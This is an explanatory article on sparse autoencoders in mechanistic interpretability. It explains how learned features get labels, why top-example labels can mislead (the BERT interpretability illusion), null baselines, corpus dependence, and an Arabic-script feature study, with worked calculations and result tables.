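# Checking learned features against text: how to tell a concept from a chance pattern

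## What it means to say that a learned direction stands for a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into many features, most of which are inactive on any given word. A person or another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", usually after reading the few texts that activate the feature most strongly. This practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. People search for features by label, monitor them for signs of harmful requests, and change a model's behaviour by turning them up or down. These uses all depend on accurate labels, but a label can be wrong even if it fits every text used to choose it.

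### Directions in a crowded space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The lists in a real model have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same.

The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation vector as a sum of such directions. If "French" has one direction and "cooking" another, the vector for a word in a French recipe is roughly the sum of the two, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present.

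Most neurons, the individual numbers in the list, don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Concepts that share the space this way interfere with one another, because each concept's direction also points slightly along its neighbours. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare and seldom occur together.

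*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number. The value +1 stands for the first concept, −1 for the second, and 0 for neither. Reading the number back fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel out. If each occurs independently once in a hundred tokens, that happens once in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two numbers. When the concepts were common, the network stored only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, so the premise of the whole method is still a hypothesis.

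### What an SAE computes

If a model adds up arrows, an SAE tries to work out which arrows went into the sum. Write *x* for the activation vector. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *w*ᵢ is a list of weights, *b*ᵢ is an offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The feature fires when the result is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

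$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *c* is a constant vector. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activation of each feature that fires, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The directions must also have a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest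 features on each token.

In a small example, *x* = (3.1, 2.1) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder weights equal the directions, each offset is −0.1 and *c* is zero. The first feature's activation is 3.1 − 0.1 = 3 and the second's is 2. The third's is −3.64 before ReLU, which turns it into 0. The rebuilt vector is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the loss is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52.

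Suppose that the first feature stands for San Francisco and the second for bridges, and that a single feature pointing along (3, 2), "bridges in San Francisco", replaces them both. It rebuilds the same vector by firing at about 3.6, with a penalty of 0.36, and the loss on this token drops to 0.38. The loss measures only reconstruction error and the penalty, so somebody has to check afterwards whether the learned features match concepts that have names.

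Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

### How a feature gets its name

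An SAE represents its features as numbers. To name a feature, a researcher runs the model and the SAE over a large collection of text (a corpus) and records how strongly the feature fires on each token. The researcher then sorts the texts by their strongest activation, reads the top ten or twenty (the feature's top examples), and writes down what they have in common. Shu and colleagues call this method MaxAct. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with texts from the top 20, and the pipeline in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) extracts the ten highest-activating sentences for each feature and bases the feature's explanation on them.

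Whether each feature responds to only one pattern is in doubt. The usual defence of identifying that pattern from the feature's strongest examples assumes that it does, because features are sparse.

Even for a direction chosen at random in activation space, some ten sentences in a corpus will score highest. Models tend to place similar texts near each other, so those ten may well resemble one another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that it is unsafe to infer what a neuron has learned to detect from a pattern shared by its top sentences. Readers who look for a theme in ten sentences will also sometimes find one that is there by accident.

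Ten texts are also a very small sample. A feature that fires on one token in ten thousand fires 10,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The top ten are only a thousandth of those activations, and they are the most extreme ones.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strong activations of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet better than the weak ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly a thousand of the feature's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that, by these grades, the median text that activates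 the feature is irrelevant to the bridge.

A reply under the post objected that the size of an activation matters, since removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues defend their labels in much the same way. This defence works only for a label that is limited to strong activations, and such a label needs a stated threshold. It doesn't justify counting every nonzero activation as a detection of the bridge. One remedy is to draw examples from the feature's whole activation range, so that the label has to account for weak activations too. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI does this by taking examples from each tenth of the range.

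### Four claims inside one label

Someone who writes "Golden Gate Bridge" beside a feature may be claiming any of the following:

1. The feature's top examples share a pattern.
2. The label predicts where the feature fires on held-out text.
3. The pattern would not appear under a null baseline, which is the same test run where no learned meaning should exist.
4. The model uses the feature in the way that the label suggests.

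Each needs its own evidence. Reading the top examples can settle only the first, and it works best when several people read them without seeing each other's guesses.

Held-out text, strictly defined, is text that was not used to train the dictionary or to choose or name the feature. Studies often meet only part of this definition. For example, the thousand activations that Claude 3 Opus graded came from the dataset that Templeton and colleagues had used to train their SAE.

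The same team also tested labels on text they wrote for the purpose. They settled on the label "errors in code" for one feature. It fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program, which would also fit the label "typos". But it did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it did fire on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, neither of which contains a typo. Unlike another look at the same top examples, any of these tests could have ruled out a label. However, hand-written tests are few, and people think of the ones that suit their hypothesis.

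Two rates describe how well a label predicts firing. *Specificity* is how often texts on which the feature fires contain the concept. *Sensitivity* is how often the feature fires on texts that contain the concept. (These terms follow the SAE literature. Statisticians call the first rate precision and use "specificity" for something else.) Suppose 200 sentences in a corpus mention the bridge, and a feature fires on 60 sentences, 54 of which mention it. Its specificity is 54/60, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 54/200, or 27%. The ten sentences on which it fires most strongly could all mention the bridge, so reading only those would not reveal that the feature misses nearly three-quarters of the sentences that do.

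*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early example of this gap, a feature that fires only on apostrophes but not on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the problem across a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that made the feature fire, without any label, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of those made the feature fire. They looked closely at 1,347 features with high auto-interpretability scores, meaning that a language model given only the label could predict well where the feature fires. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

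Poor imitation explains little of the failure to respond to the new texts. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. The 82 failures make up only 6% of the 1,347 cases, and most well-scored features did respond to texts closely resembling their own examples. How the rest of the dictionary behaves is less clear, because Tian and colleagues filtered out about four in five features before the test. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features.

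Some of the misses result from the loss itself. Suppose one feature stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on the token "short", and the penalty counts both. If the direction for "short" also includes the S direction, the "short" feature alone can give an equally good reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The S feature then stops firing on "short", though its top examples still begin with S. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Chanin and colleagues that found this case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

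### What a null baseline takes away

A label can accurately predict when a feature fires without describing anything the model learned. Null baselines test for this, and three kinds are common.

With *random texts*, the experimenter gives readers sets of randomly chosen sentences and asks what the sentences in each set have in common. The share of sets in which readers report a pattern shows how much of the naming comes from the readers alone.

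In a *random directions* test, a researcher replaces the learned direction with a random one, then sorts and reads the text as usual, with the same model and corpus. If random directions yield labels as readily as learned features do, a convincing label is no evidence for the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole dictionaries. One of their baselines fixes every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains only the rest of the SAE.

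For an *untrained model* control, the experimenter keeps the architecture, fills it with random weights, trains an SAE on its activations and labels the SAE's features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) justify this control by arguing that a sound measure should separate what a model learned in training from what was already present in the text or the architecture. A random network still passes along information about which word it received, so a feature that fires on a single word can arise even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore add a stricter control that replaces each token's input vector with fresh random noise, which removes even the identity of the word.

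A feature for the word "the" might pass the first of these tests but fail the last. Its label would then describe the texts accurately but would not be evidence of anything the model learned in training.

### Whether the model uses the feature

An SAE trains only on activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could therefore reflect structure in the training text that is irrelevant to the network's function. Testing this requires an intervention. A common one is steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs and observing how its output changes.

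Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. When they held the code-error feature at three times its maximum on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they held the same feature at a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

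The effects fit the labels, and the labels came only from texts on which the features fire, so the agreement is evidence for the labels. But ten times the maximum is far above any value seen in the data, and a ReLU feature never becomes negative by itself. These experiments therefore show more about what a direction does outside its normal range than about what the feature contributes at the strengths that occur in ordinary text. Setting the feature to zero where it would normally fire tests that contribution more directly, because it removes only what was already there.

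## One BERT neuron read on four text collections

The warning that top examples can mislead goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues at Google Research. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Without using an SAE, they took single numbers from BERT's activation vectors and tried to work out what each one stood for. Many of the numbers seemed to have clear meanings on one collection of text, but many of those meanings disappeared when the team checked them on another.

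On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to stand for song titles. The sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a new contract. On sentences from novels, the top sentences for the same neuron in the same model described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

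### The experiment

BERT adds a special token to the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the final-layer vector at that token to represent the whole sentence. In the version that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, this vector has 768 numbers. By "neuron" they mean one of these numbers. To compare neurons with other directions, they gave each sentence *x* a score along a direction *v*:

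$$v \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i x_i$$

For neuron 221, *v* is 1 in position 221 and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the neuron's activation. For a random direction, all 768 numbers contribute to the score.

The researchers scored 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. Two readers then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. A set held the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The readers knew which corpus the set came from but not how the sentences had been selected. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a similarity in form, such as equal length, and at least three of the ten sentences had to show it.

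| What the readers saw | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in top sentences were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about five for random sentences.

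These percentages describe how readable individual sets were. To check whether each neuron kept the same meaning across the four corpora, the team counted the distinct patterns readers had found for it, treating equivalent descriptions as one. The average was 2.5 patterns per neuron, compared with the one expected if a neuron had the same meaning in every corpus.

### Why random directions did as well as neurons

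A neuron in BERT's final vector is one axis of the space, and there is little reason to expect that axis to be special. Elhage and colleagues explain that some layers apply a function such as ReLU to each number separately, which encourages training to line concepts up with single numbers. They call this a privileged basis. The vector that a transformer such as BERT passes from layer to layer has no such basis, and concepts can lie along any direction in it.

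Choosing one of BERT's axes was therefore much like choosing a random direction, so the similar results are unsurprising. The results show that readable top examples are not evidence that a direction is special. Other directions in the same space may still represent concepts. The results don't necessarily apply to neurons that have a privileged basis, or to SAE features, whose directions are learned in training.

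Shi and colleagues point out that the paper reports no confidence intervals. The standard Wilson formula gives 95% intervals of 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The gap between top sentences and random ones is therefore clear, but with so few sets the readers could have missed a 10- or 15-point advantage for neurons over random directions.

### Where the patterns come from

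Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the geometry of BERT's space and to the readers.

Each corpus covers a narrow range of English. On a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, the four corpora form separate clusters, and a linear classifier could usually tell from the vector alone which corpus a sentence came from. Suppose a space has two axes, with questions around (0, 5) and sentences from novels around (0, −5). The top question along the first axis might be at (3, 5) and the top sentence from a novel at (3, −5). Both have an activation of 3, but they are ten units apart and may have nothing in common.

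Neuron 221 could still stand for songs if the other corpora contain few questions about songs. Their top sentences would then activate it only weakly, and would rank first because nothing else in those corpora activated it more. Activation strengths offer a partial check. If this were the general explanation, a neuron's top ten sentences in one corpus should score clearly above its top ten in another. But across all neurons and all pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. The explanation remains possible for the other 62%.

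Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. A likely reason is that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space. To test this, the team found the ten nearest neighbours of each top sentence in the full space. They compared the distances to these neighbours with the distances between the top sentences, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where readers had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (*p* = 0.0004). In two of the four corpora taken alone, the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The team concludes that the patterns arise primarily from these neighbourhoods, but both averages are close to zero, so the test is better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute than that they are the main cause.

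In the Quora results, the 1% of questions that lie furthest from the rest fill 48% of all top-ten places. One of them, about a Dr. Dre lyric, is full of nested quotation marks and reaches the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Neuron 221's song questions also contain nested quotation marks, so its apparent theme may come partly from these outliers. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% of sentences and when it left out 10%.

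Readers supplied some of the patterns themselves. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. The table also shows that a second reader helps. Individual readers reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 readings of random sentences (33%), but only 14% of the random sets passed when two readers had to agree that there was a pattern. Some of those patterns may be real, since random sentences from one corpus can share a topic.

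### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is *global*, it has a direction that leads to more and more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies. If the concept is *local*, the sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

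The top ten sentences aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because a cluster at the edge of the space looks like the end of a long trend. The team therefore examined the whole range of activations. In each corpus, they sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation, cut the list into five equal groups and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. If the count always rose or always fell from one group to the next, they called the neuron-token pair *monotonic*. They tested the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus.

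Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these are monotonic. Chance alone would therefore make 2/120 of the pairs monotonic, or 1.7%. The measured rates in single corpora were much higher, from 22.7% to 29.6%. In all four corpora at once, 1.9% of pairs were monotonic. This looks close to 1.7%, but chance would have to succeed four times in a row:

$$\left(\frac{2}{120}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{12{,}960{,}000} \approx 0.000008\%$$

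The 915 tokens and 768 neurons form 702,720 pairs. By chance alone, none would be expected to pass in all four corpora, but about 13,000 did.

That baseline is very easy to beat because it ignores how common monotonic pairs already are in each corpus. Multiplying the four measured rates gives a fairer baseline of about 0.5% (0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278), the share to expect if trends in one corpus were unrelated to trends in the others. The measured 1.9% is still almost four times as high. For a global direction, the token should also become steadily more common in all four corpora or steadily rarer in all four. About 1.6% of pairs meet this condition, while the same multiplication, done separately for rising and falling counts, predicts only 0.06%.

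So some directions in BERT's space have a consistent relation to particular words, but it is less certain that these directions represent concepts. The words with the most such trends include "can", "is", "are" and "was". A neuron that tracked sentence length could produce many of these trends, since long sentences contain more of every common word.

Corpora also agree more when they are more similar. When a pair was monotonic in both collections drawn from Wikipedia, the trend went in the same direction about 98% of the time. For Quora questions and novels, the figure was about 85%.

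A neuron may respond to a global concept even if its top ten sentences don't show it. If a direction mixes ten concepts equally, each top sentence may express a different one, and the list will look like noise.

### Reading SAE features on several corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied sentence vectors from BERT's final layer and looked informally at two earlier layers. A BERT neuron always has ten highest-scoring sentences, but an SAE feature can stay at zero throughout a corpus.

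Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over ten million tokens of RedPajama, a general text collection. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired. On the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the dictionaries' training text, only 1% never fired. Part of the 15% was due to using shorter passages than in training; with full-length passages, only 5% never fired on RedPajama. A smaller dictionary had a smaller share of rarely active features, so the team suggested that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training text.

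*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* contains the nearest SAE counterpart to the BERT experiment. A language model labelled the same features of a small model, Pythia-160M, separately on the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. Of 258 features, 190 fired in all four. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, labels of the same feature from different corpora averaged 0.84, compared with 0.94 for paraphrases of one label and 0.85 for labels that two language models wrote from the same examples. Changing the corpus changed a label about as much as changing the labeller did. Knowing the similarity between labels of unrelated features would help interpret this result, because 0.84 might mean real agreement or just a shared style.

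The same study scored how well each label predicted when its feature fired. On one measure, where 0.5 is chance, the average score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across corpora. But stable differences between features accounted for only 15% of the variation in scores, so a feature's score on one corpus was a poor predictor of its score on another. The change of corpus need not be the cause, because the figure was similar, 18%, when new examples were drawn from a single corpus. Some of the variation between corpora may also be legitimate, since a feature for web text need not score well on code. These scores therefore suggest a noisy measurement more than a change in what the features mean.

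### The corpus that trained the dictionary

Neuron 221 was one direction with several readings. With an SAE, the choice of text also affects which directions exist to be read.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They used the Pile for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The two differed only modestly in variance explained, the usual measure. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE 81%.

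The difference between the chat SAE and the Pile SAE was much clearer for refusal. The team averaged the model's activation vectors at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracted the same average for 64 harmless ones. Earlier work had identified the resulting "refusal direction" as important to whether a model declines a request. The team then tried to reconstruct this direction from a small number of features from each SAE. One feature from the chat SAE approximated it better than 32 features from the Pile SAE.

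The features also seemed to mean different things, though the team read both sets on the same chat text. The most important feature in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the feature closest to the refusal direction often fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The team suggests that it represents references to harm in general. Text about harm is common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are rare, and an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by using one for something rare.

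Training text even mattered more than the model version. An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so some of the difference may come from the random start of training.

Other work also supports training on specialised text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical features than Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma. However, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), which tested SAEs on words with several meanings, found that SAEs trained on text from the test's domain had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than those trained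 on general text.

So if one dictionary lacks a refusal feature, that is weak evidence that the model has no concept of refusal. The concept may just have been rare in the text used to train the SAE.

### Moving a feature to new text

A stricter test than relabelling is to choose a feature on one dataset and check whether the same feature, unchanged, still detects the concept on another. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give an example from Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* An automatic label described one feature as "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase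 in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one at all. It seems to detect an English expression more than a kind of room, which top examples in English alone could not show.

This was one of eight tests in which the text changed between training and testing. In others, the team altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers built from SAE features often performed worse than ordinary logistic regression on the full activation vectors, possibly because they relied on features with only an accidental link to the task. But when a language model picked out such features and the team removed them, the living-room classifier improved by only 0.024. Most of the loss came from relevant features that did not generalize to the changed text.

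New text can also reveal a concept that a feature's label missed. Another automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature reached an AUC of 0.989 on a test about Italy, so it seems to have responded to Italian things in general.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. They searched a dictionary of 131,000 Gemma 2 features, using 2,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset. Then they tested the best single features on four other kinds of question. One set asked for *n* × *t* when the text gave *n* but not *t*. Another asked the age of either a film star or an invented person.

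On further SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activation vector, reached about 90%. Elsewhere, several features did well on the equations and a few on the celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes/no questions. Rewording the SQuAD prompts made little difference, so the change of subject caused the poor results. The linear probe also transferred unevenly and did badly on the celebrities, so poor transfer is not unique to SAEs.

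When Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary separately on each dataset, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but it was generally not one that the SQuAD search had found. "Answerable question" would therefore be too broad a label for many of the SQuAD features, which behave much like the dataset-level concepts in BERT. Combining up to five features did not solve the problem.

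So a label that fits an SAE feature on one kind of text may fail on another, as happened with BERT's neurons. But there is no evidence that SAE features take on unrelated meanings as readily as those neurons did. The living-room feature had a narrower meaning than its label, which is a milder fault than having no stable meaning.

### What a second corpus can and cannot rule out

An explanation needs testing on a second corpus, even if it has been tested on new examples from the first. In *N2G*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) responded to the BERT warning by turning ten of a neuron's top twenty examples into an explicit rule and testing it on the other ten. In a six-layer model, the rules' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) on tokens where the neuron fired fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last. Failing this test counts against a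 rule, but passing it would not rule out the BERT illusion, because all twenty are top examples from the same corpus. For example, "questions about songs" might well have passed for neuron 221.

A second corpus can show that a label doesn't hold everywhere, or that a theme such as nested quotation marks is specific to the first corpus. The most direct test is to keep the first label and check its predictions on the new text. Writing a new label for each corpus, as the BERT readers did, makes it easier to imagine patterns that aren't there.

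A feature can have a single meaning even if it gets two different labels. All nine published top sentences for neuron 221 contain a proper name, of a person, a band or a football club. Perhaps the neuron responds to names, and each corpus has its own kind of sentence about them. Or perhaps names are so common that almost any nine sentences would all contain one. More top examples won't settle this, so somebody would have to check whether sentences with names score higher than similar sentences without them.

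A feature's silence on a second corpus is informative only if that corpus contains the concept. If the corpus never mentions living rooms, a living-room feature should stay silent. If it has 30 independent mentions and the feature fires on none of them, the feature's sensitivity on that kind of text is probably below about 10%. Staying silent when the concept is absent also doesn't show that a feature detects the concept reliably. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar inputs can come with much poorer detection on familiar ones.

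Agreement between two corpora supports a label most strongly when the corpora differ in ways that matter to the label, such as language, subject or format. Two samples of Wikipedia are likely to share accidental patterns. Even very different corpora might give matching labels for some random directions, so this test also needs a random-direction baseline.

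## An Arabic-script feature measured over a whole corpus

Testing a label on new text requires deciding which texts contain the concept. If the person who named the feature also decides this, they can stretch the label to fit the results. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing concepts that a computer can recognize from the characters alone. Their main example is a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. They compared the feature's activations, from weakest to strongest, with a formula for Arabic script across 40 million tokens.

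The feature is one of 4,096 in a dictionary that breaks down the activity of the 512 neurons in a single-layer language model. Each neuron passes through its own ReLU, so unlike the numbers in BERT's final vector, the neurons have a privileged basis and might well stand for concepts individually.

### A formula for Arabic script

The formula is a log-likelihood ratio. For a string of text *s*,

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

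The numerator is the string's probability in Arabic-script text, and the denominator is its probability in the whole corpus. A positive score means that the string is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the corpus as a whole.

The top is hard to estimate directly, so the team used Bayes' rule to rewrite it as *P*(Arabic | *s*) × *P*(*s*) / *P*(Arabic). *P*(*s*) then cancels:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic script} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic script})}$$

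A computer can calculate the new numerator from the characters, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, reserves certain blocks of numbers for Arabic script. If every character in the string comes from those blocks, the probability is 1. Otherwise, the team set it to 10⁻¹⁰. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens. With that figure as the denominator, an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6 in natural logarithms, and a string containing an English letter scores about −16.4.

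For most text, the formula works as a yes-or-no test. Scores fall in between when a token holds only part of a character, as often happens outside the Latin alphabet. For those tokens, the team sampled places where the token occurred and used the share that were in Arabic script. A feature may also fire on a token partly because of the text before it, so the team scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest score.

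### From the weakest activations to the strongest

Of the tokens on which the feature fired, 81% were in Arabic script. The share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Even at the weakest activations, Arabic script was about 190 times as common as chance would predict (25% against 0.13%). But treating a barely active feature as a sign of Arabic would be wrong three times in four, at least by the formula's count.

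That count is somewhat strict, because the formula classes all characters that Arabic shares with other scripts, including punctuation, as non-Arabic. An activation on a full stop in an Arabic paragraph therefore counts as a false alarm. It is unclear how many of the weak activations this explains.

Bricken and colleagues also weighted each activation by its strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. They argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was defended in the same way, but the argument is better founded here because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation. The team concedes that for larger models the argument rests on conjecture and rules of thumb.

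Across the whole range, the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the formula's score, with the score thresholded at zero, was 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none. False alarms and misses both lower the correlation. For two rare yes-or-no events, it is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough estimate because activations vary in strength, which also affects the correlation.

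The feature's misses followed a pattern. In a sample of Arabic text, it did not fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. The tokenizer also splits some Arabic letters into two tokens. The main feature fired only on the second token, and a third feature fired on the first. Arabic script therefore corresponds to a small group of features, and someone who used only the most active one as a detector would miss one of the most common words in the language.

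To check whether the model uses the feature, the team also set it to zero on text where it would normally fire. In one short passage, this made every Arabic-script token less likely, and the only token that became more likely was a full stop. The result fits the label, and setting the feature to zero avoids the extreme activations of the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

### The closest neuron

A dictionary would add little if one of the 512 neurons already responded to Arabic script. The team first looked through each neuron's top 20 examples. Only one neuron had any Arabic among them, and its examples were eighteen in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic.

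Top examples can mislead, so the search for a matching neuron also used correlation with the feature's activations over about 40 million examples. The best match responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of the text that activated it. The same neuron was the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. The Arabic feature's direction is spread over many neurons. In magnitude, 27 of the coefficients are at least 0.1, and the three largest are negative.

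So the SAE found a detector that no single neuron provides. Showing that the model learned the concept in training requires a comparison with an untrained model, which the team also ran.

### DNA, base64 and deception

Bricken and colleagues repeated the test on three more features. One responded to Hebrew script, one to DNA sequences written as strings of A, T, C and G, and one to base64, which represents binary data, such as images, using letters, digits and two symbols.

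For DNA, the numerator of the ratio gives each of the four letters a probability of ¼, and the denominator is the product of the tokens' frequencies in the corpus. If "AGT" makes up one token in a million, its score is log((¼)³ / 10⁻⁶), or about 9.7. If "CAT" is fifty times as common, it still scores about 5.7, even though it usually refers to an animal rather than DNA. The team therefore scored DNA on groups of at least two tokens.

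| Feature | Correlation with its formula | A known source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The formula rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features respond to some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature responds to the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The formula also accepts other codes |

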